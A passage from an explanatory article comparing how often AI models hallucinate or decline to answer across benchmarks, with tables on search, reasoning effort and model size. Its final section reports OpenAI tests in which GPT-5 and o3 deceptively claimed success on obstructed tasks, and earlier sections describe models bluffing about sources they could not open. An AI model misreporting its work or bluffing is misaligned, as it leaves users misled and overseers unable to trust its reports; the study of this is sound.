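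| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 37.2 | 51.8 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate, giving it the best result of any configuration. Nearly all of the improvement came from research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2's rate rose by 2 points in law, and Opus 4.5's rose by 3 points in programming.

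These rates are much higher than those in earlier tests of long answers. In OpenAI's tests with browsing enabled, five of its reasoning models got between 0.6% and 5.7% of their claims wrong, depending on the model and prompt set. Those prompts mostly cover well-documented topics, whereas HalluHard focuses on obscure ones and also requires each claim to match its citation. A 30% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often an assistant with search misleads people in everyday use.

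On research questions, models invented far fewer sources when they could search. The share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Models still often misreported what their sources contained. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues think GPT-5.2 improved less because it more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages.

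With web search, a model may also have to admit that it found a paper but couldn't open it. An honest response would give the title and say that the model hasn't read the full text. Filling in the details instead is bluffing, just like inventing a birthday, and the real citation makes the bluff harder to spot.

In the three fields with citations, the claim error rate also rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn appeared again. A model receives the whole conversation each time it responds, so it works partly from its own earlier mistakes. In programming the rate fell, probably because the requests narrowed from building something to fixing one function, which left fewer opportunities to make things up.

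### Size, knowledge and caution

Larger models had lower claim error rates in both the GPT-5 and Claude families. This seems to contradict AA-Omniscience, on which Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than Opus. Most of the difference arises because the two benchmarks measure different things. The table lists eight models that appear in both sets of results, ordered by their HalluHard rate without search. The third column is calculated from the March 2026 AA-Omniscience figures and leaves out partly correct answers.

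| Model | Hallucination rate, AA-Omniscience | Wrong share of attempted answers, AA-Omniscience | Average rate, HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 61% | 50% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 41% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 42% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 80% | 56% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 50% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 82% | 62% | 76.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 90% | 69% | 77.1% |
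| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 56% | 79.5% |

The models' ranking on HalluHard is close to their ranking by the share of attempted quiz answers they got wrong (a rank correlation of about 0.75) and almost unrelated to their ranking by quiz hallucination rate (about −0.1). Gemini 3 Pro, which hardly ever declined a quiz question, did about as well on HalluHard as Opus 4.5, which declined far more. Haiku was the most cautious model on the quiz and the worst on HalluHard. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, and the reasoning settings in the tests don't match exactly, but a low hallucination rate on a quiz evidently doesn't predict reliable long answers.

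Larger models' claims are more often supported, which is good for users. This is not evidence that larger models admit ignorance more readily, because HalluHard gives no direct credit for doing so. Haiku may have been as cautious in these conversations as it was on the quiz, but most of the claims it made still failed.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* points out that Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7 did badly on this benchmark despite ranking well on others, which raises the suspicion that their developers optimised them for benchmark scores. But both models also make many errors on AA-Omniscience, or rank below other strong models there, so gaps in their knowledge could explain much of the result without such tuning.

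### Invented names and obscure ones

To observe abstention directly, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions. Some asked about artworks and research papers that don't exist. Others used the same templates to ask about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were much more likely to decline the questions about invented items, and tended to make up answers about the obscure ones.

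Fan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to guess about obscure items than invented ones because obscure items appear a few times in the training text and invented ones don't appear at all. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found something similar inside that model, where a familiar name suppressed the default of declining to answer even though the model couldn't supply the fact. A test built from made-up names can therefore overstate how well a model admits ignorance in practice, since someone who asks about a minor court case or a rarely cited paper is usually asking about something real.

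The models also abstained substantially more on the short questions than in the long conversations. This suggests that they abstain less when they have to write a detailed response with citations, but the two tests asked about different things, so the format may not be the only reason.

### What reasoning adds to a long answer

Reasoning lowered GPT-5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%. It did not help DeepSeek V3.2, whose rate was 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it. Increasing reasoning effort had mixed results, as the next table shows for legal questions. The last column is the number of claims checked multiplied by the error rate.

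| Model and effort | Claim error rate | Different sources cited | Claims checked | Failed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4% | 647 | 1,267 | about 590 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 28.8% | 798 | 1,449 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 33.5% | 882 | 1,472 | about 490 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7% | 920 | 1,477 | about 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 46.2% | 734 | 1,184 | about 550 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 44.7% | 895 | 1,389 | about 620 |
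| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 44.8% | 1,073 | 1,454 | about 650 |

For Opus 4.5, more effort barely changed the error rate but produced longer answers with more claims, so a reader would see more false ones. The number of sound claims also rose, from about 640 at low effort to 800 at high. Both increases were probably larger than measured, because the grader checked at most five claims per response. A cautious writer who was unsure of the extra details would have left them out or flagged them.

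On the 350 short questions, GPT-5.2 declined far more often with reasoning than without, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's model declined less often with reasoning. AbstentionBench had found that reasoning reduced abstention, but the two reasoning models in its main comparison were open models trained on other models' worked examples. How a developer trains a model to reason seems to affect abstention more than whether the model reasons.

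### Searching for answers that don't exist

Search can supply a missing fact, but some questions have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on about 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable. The two halves were matched by length and meaning, so "How many eggs do tigers lay?" had a counterpart in "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" Each model answered with and without a tool that could search a recent copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question. On unanswerable questions, a response counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, asked for clarification or otherwise withheld a direct answer.

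| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Declined: nobody knows the answer | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Declined: false premise | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Declined: missing context | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that search improves accuracy but harms abstention. The harm is smaller than the averages suggest, because one model accounts for more than half of the average drop in abstention. That model, the 3-billion-parameter Hermes 3, declined over 60% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight models' abstention rates fell by about 2.5 points on average while their accuracy rose by about 12.6 points, and Kimi K2's abstention rate rose slightly. The larger problem is that even without search, models declined only about a quarter of the questions with missing context,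 such as "What is the capital of Georgia?"

Repeated searching seemed to make o4-mini less likely to abstain. When the researchers raised its search limit from zero to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at a limit of about seven, but its abstention rate kept falling. Higher reasoning effort tripled the cost of each correct response and lowered abstention from 46.6% to 45.4%. With about 600 unanswerable questions, that is a difference of roughly seven questions, too few to count as evidence that reasoning itself reduced abstention.

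People write down what they know far more often than they write down that something is unknown. For the unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the documents the models retrieved gave any sign that the question had no answer. Six models declined to answer 89% to 99% of the time when every retrieved document indicated there was no answer, and 16% to 20% of the time when every document seemed to support one. Some of that gap may come from the questions, since searches on obviously unanswerable questions are more likely to return documents saying they have no answer. When Xie and colleagues added invented documents indicating that the questions had no answer, the six models' average abstention rate rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search tool ranked those documents too low.

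Telling the six models in the prompt that declining was acceptable did more, raising abstention to 60.2% and lowering accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Adding examples of good abstentions raised abstention to 63.4%, with a similar loss of accuracy. The models had evidently been answering some questions that they could recognise as defective, much as they did in tests without search.

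Earlier turns in a conversation also affected whether a model declined to answer. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini the same final question after up to eight earlier turns. When the earlier questions were all answerable, the model became less likely to decline an unanswerable one as the conversation grew. When they were all unanswerable, it declined about as often or slightly more often. Ordinary conversations are more like the first case, so tests that ask each question on its own may overstate how often a model will admit ignorance in a long conversation.

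### When the documents don't contain the answer

Companies often connect a model to their own documents and expect it to answer from those alone. The documents may mention a subject without containing the answer. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking who runs the consumer goods company P&G when the documents discuss only its products and partnerships. The model may answer from memory with a name that could be out of date, and the user would reasonably assume it came from the documents.

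Their method tests for this by making three versions of the question and documents, each with different made-up names. If an answer comes from the documents, it should change along with the names. The system converts the three new answers back to the original names and gives its answer to the original question only if at least two of them match it. Otherwise it declines to answer.

The table shows how GPT-5.1 did on three sets of questions. In FaithEval, the documents don't support an answer, so the model should always decline to answer. In HotpotQA, the documents contain the answer, though some of them are irrelevant. In FEVER, the evidence is enough to judge some claims but not others.

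| Method | Declined, FaithEval | Declined, HotpotQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Declined, FEVER | Accuracy, FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 5.1% | 0.1% | 93.2% | 32.1% | 62.6% |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 38.7% | 2.0% | 91.4% | 84.3% | 40.0% |
| Replacing the names | 70.1% | 0.3% | 93.9% | 34.9% | 65.5% |

In this table, accuracy on FEVER includes correct abstentions. GPT-5.1 was more willing to decline than GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 on AA-Omniscience, but with the ordinary prompt it answered about 95% of the FaithEval questions. Its willingness to decline when it couldn't recall an answer did not extend to questions whose documents lacked the information needed. The cautious prompt helped on FaithEval but made the model decline most of the FEVER claims, including many that the evidence settled, so it mainly made it less willing to answer. Replacing the names worked better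 on all three sets but required three extra answers for every question.

This method depends on named people, places and organisations. It works outside the model, like the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested, so it makes the whole system more careful without making the model itself more likely to admit ignorance.

### Admitting that a task was not done

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, has to report on its own work as well as on the world. In OpenAI's tests of obstructed tasks, GPT-5's reasoning model responded deceptively 9% of the time when an image was missing, compared with 87% for o3. When a programming task was impossible to complete, the rates were 17% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 47% for o3.

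GPT-5 was about ten times less likely than the earlier model to bluff about a missing image, but its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge, fell only from 87% to 82%. GPT-5's training on similar impossible tasks probably explains most of the difference. Missing images and failed tools are also easier to detect, because the missing image or the error message is apparent in the conversation, while a question about an obscure person contains no sign that the model doesn't know the answer.

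The remaining failures matter more in long work than in a single exchange. Suppose an agent meets four such obstacles during a project and has a 17% chance of misreporting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it misreports at least one is 1 − 0.83⁴, or about 53%. At o3's rate of 47%, the chance would be about 92%. Real obstacles differ in difficulty, and an agent that misreports one may be more likely to misreport the next, so the true figure could be lower.

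The GPT-5 results and OpenAI's later claim that GPT-6.1 Terra is more likely to disclose such obstacles are both based on the company's own evaluations. An independent test would give the same models a factual quiz, a cited report to write, a search with nothing to find and an obstructed task, and count how often they admit what they don't know or couldn't do. It would also have to follow an agent over hours of work, because a model may detect a failed step early and still omit it from the final report.
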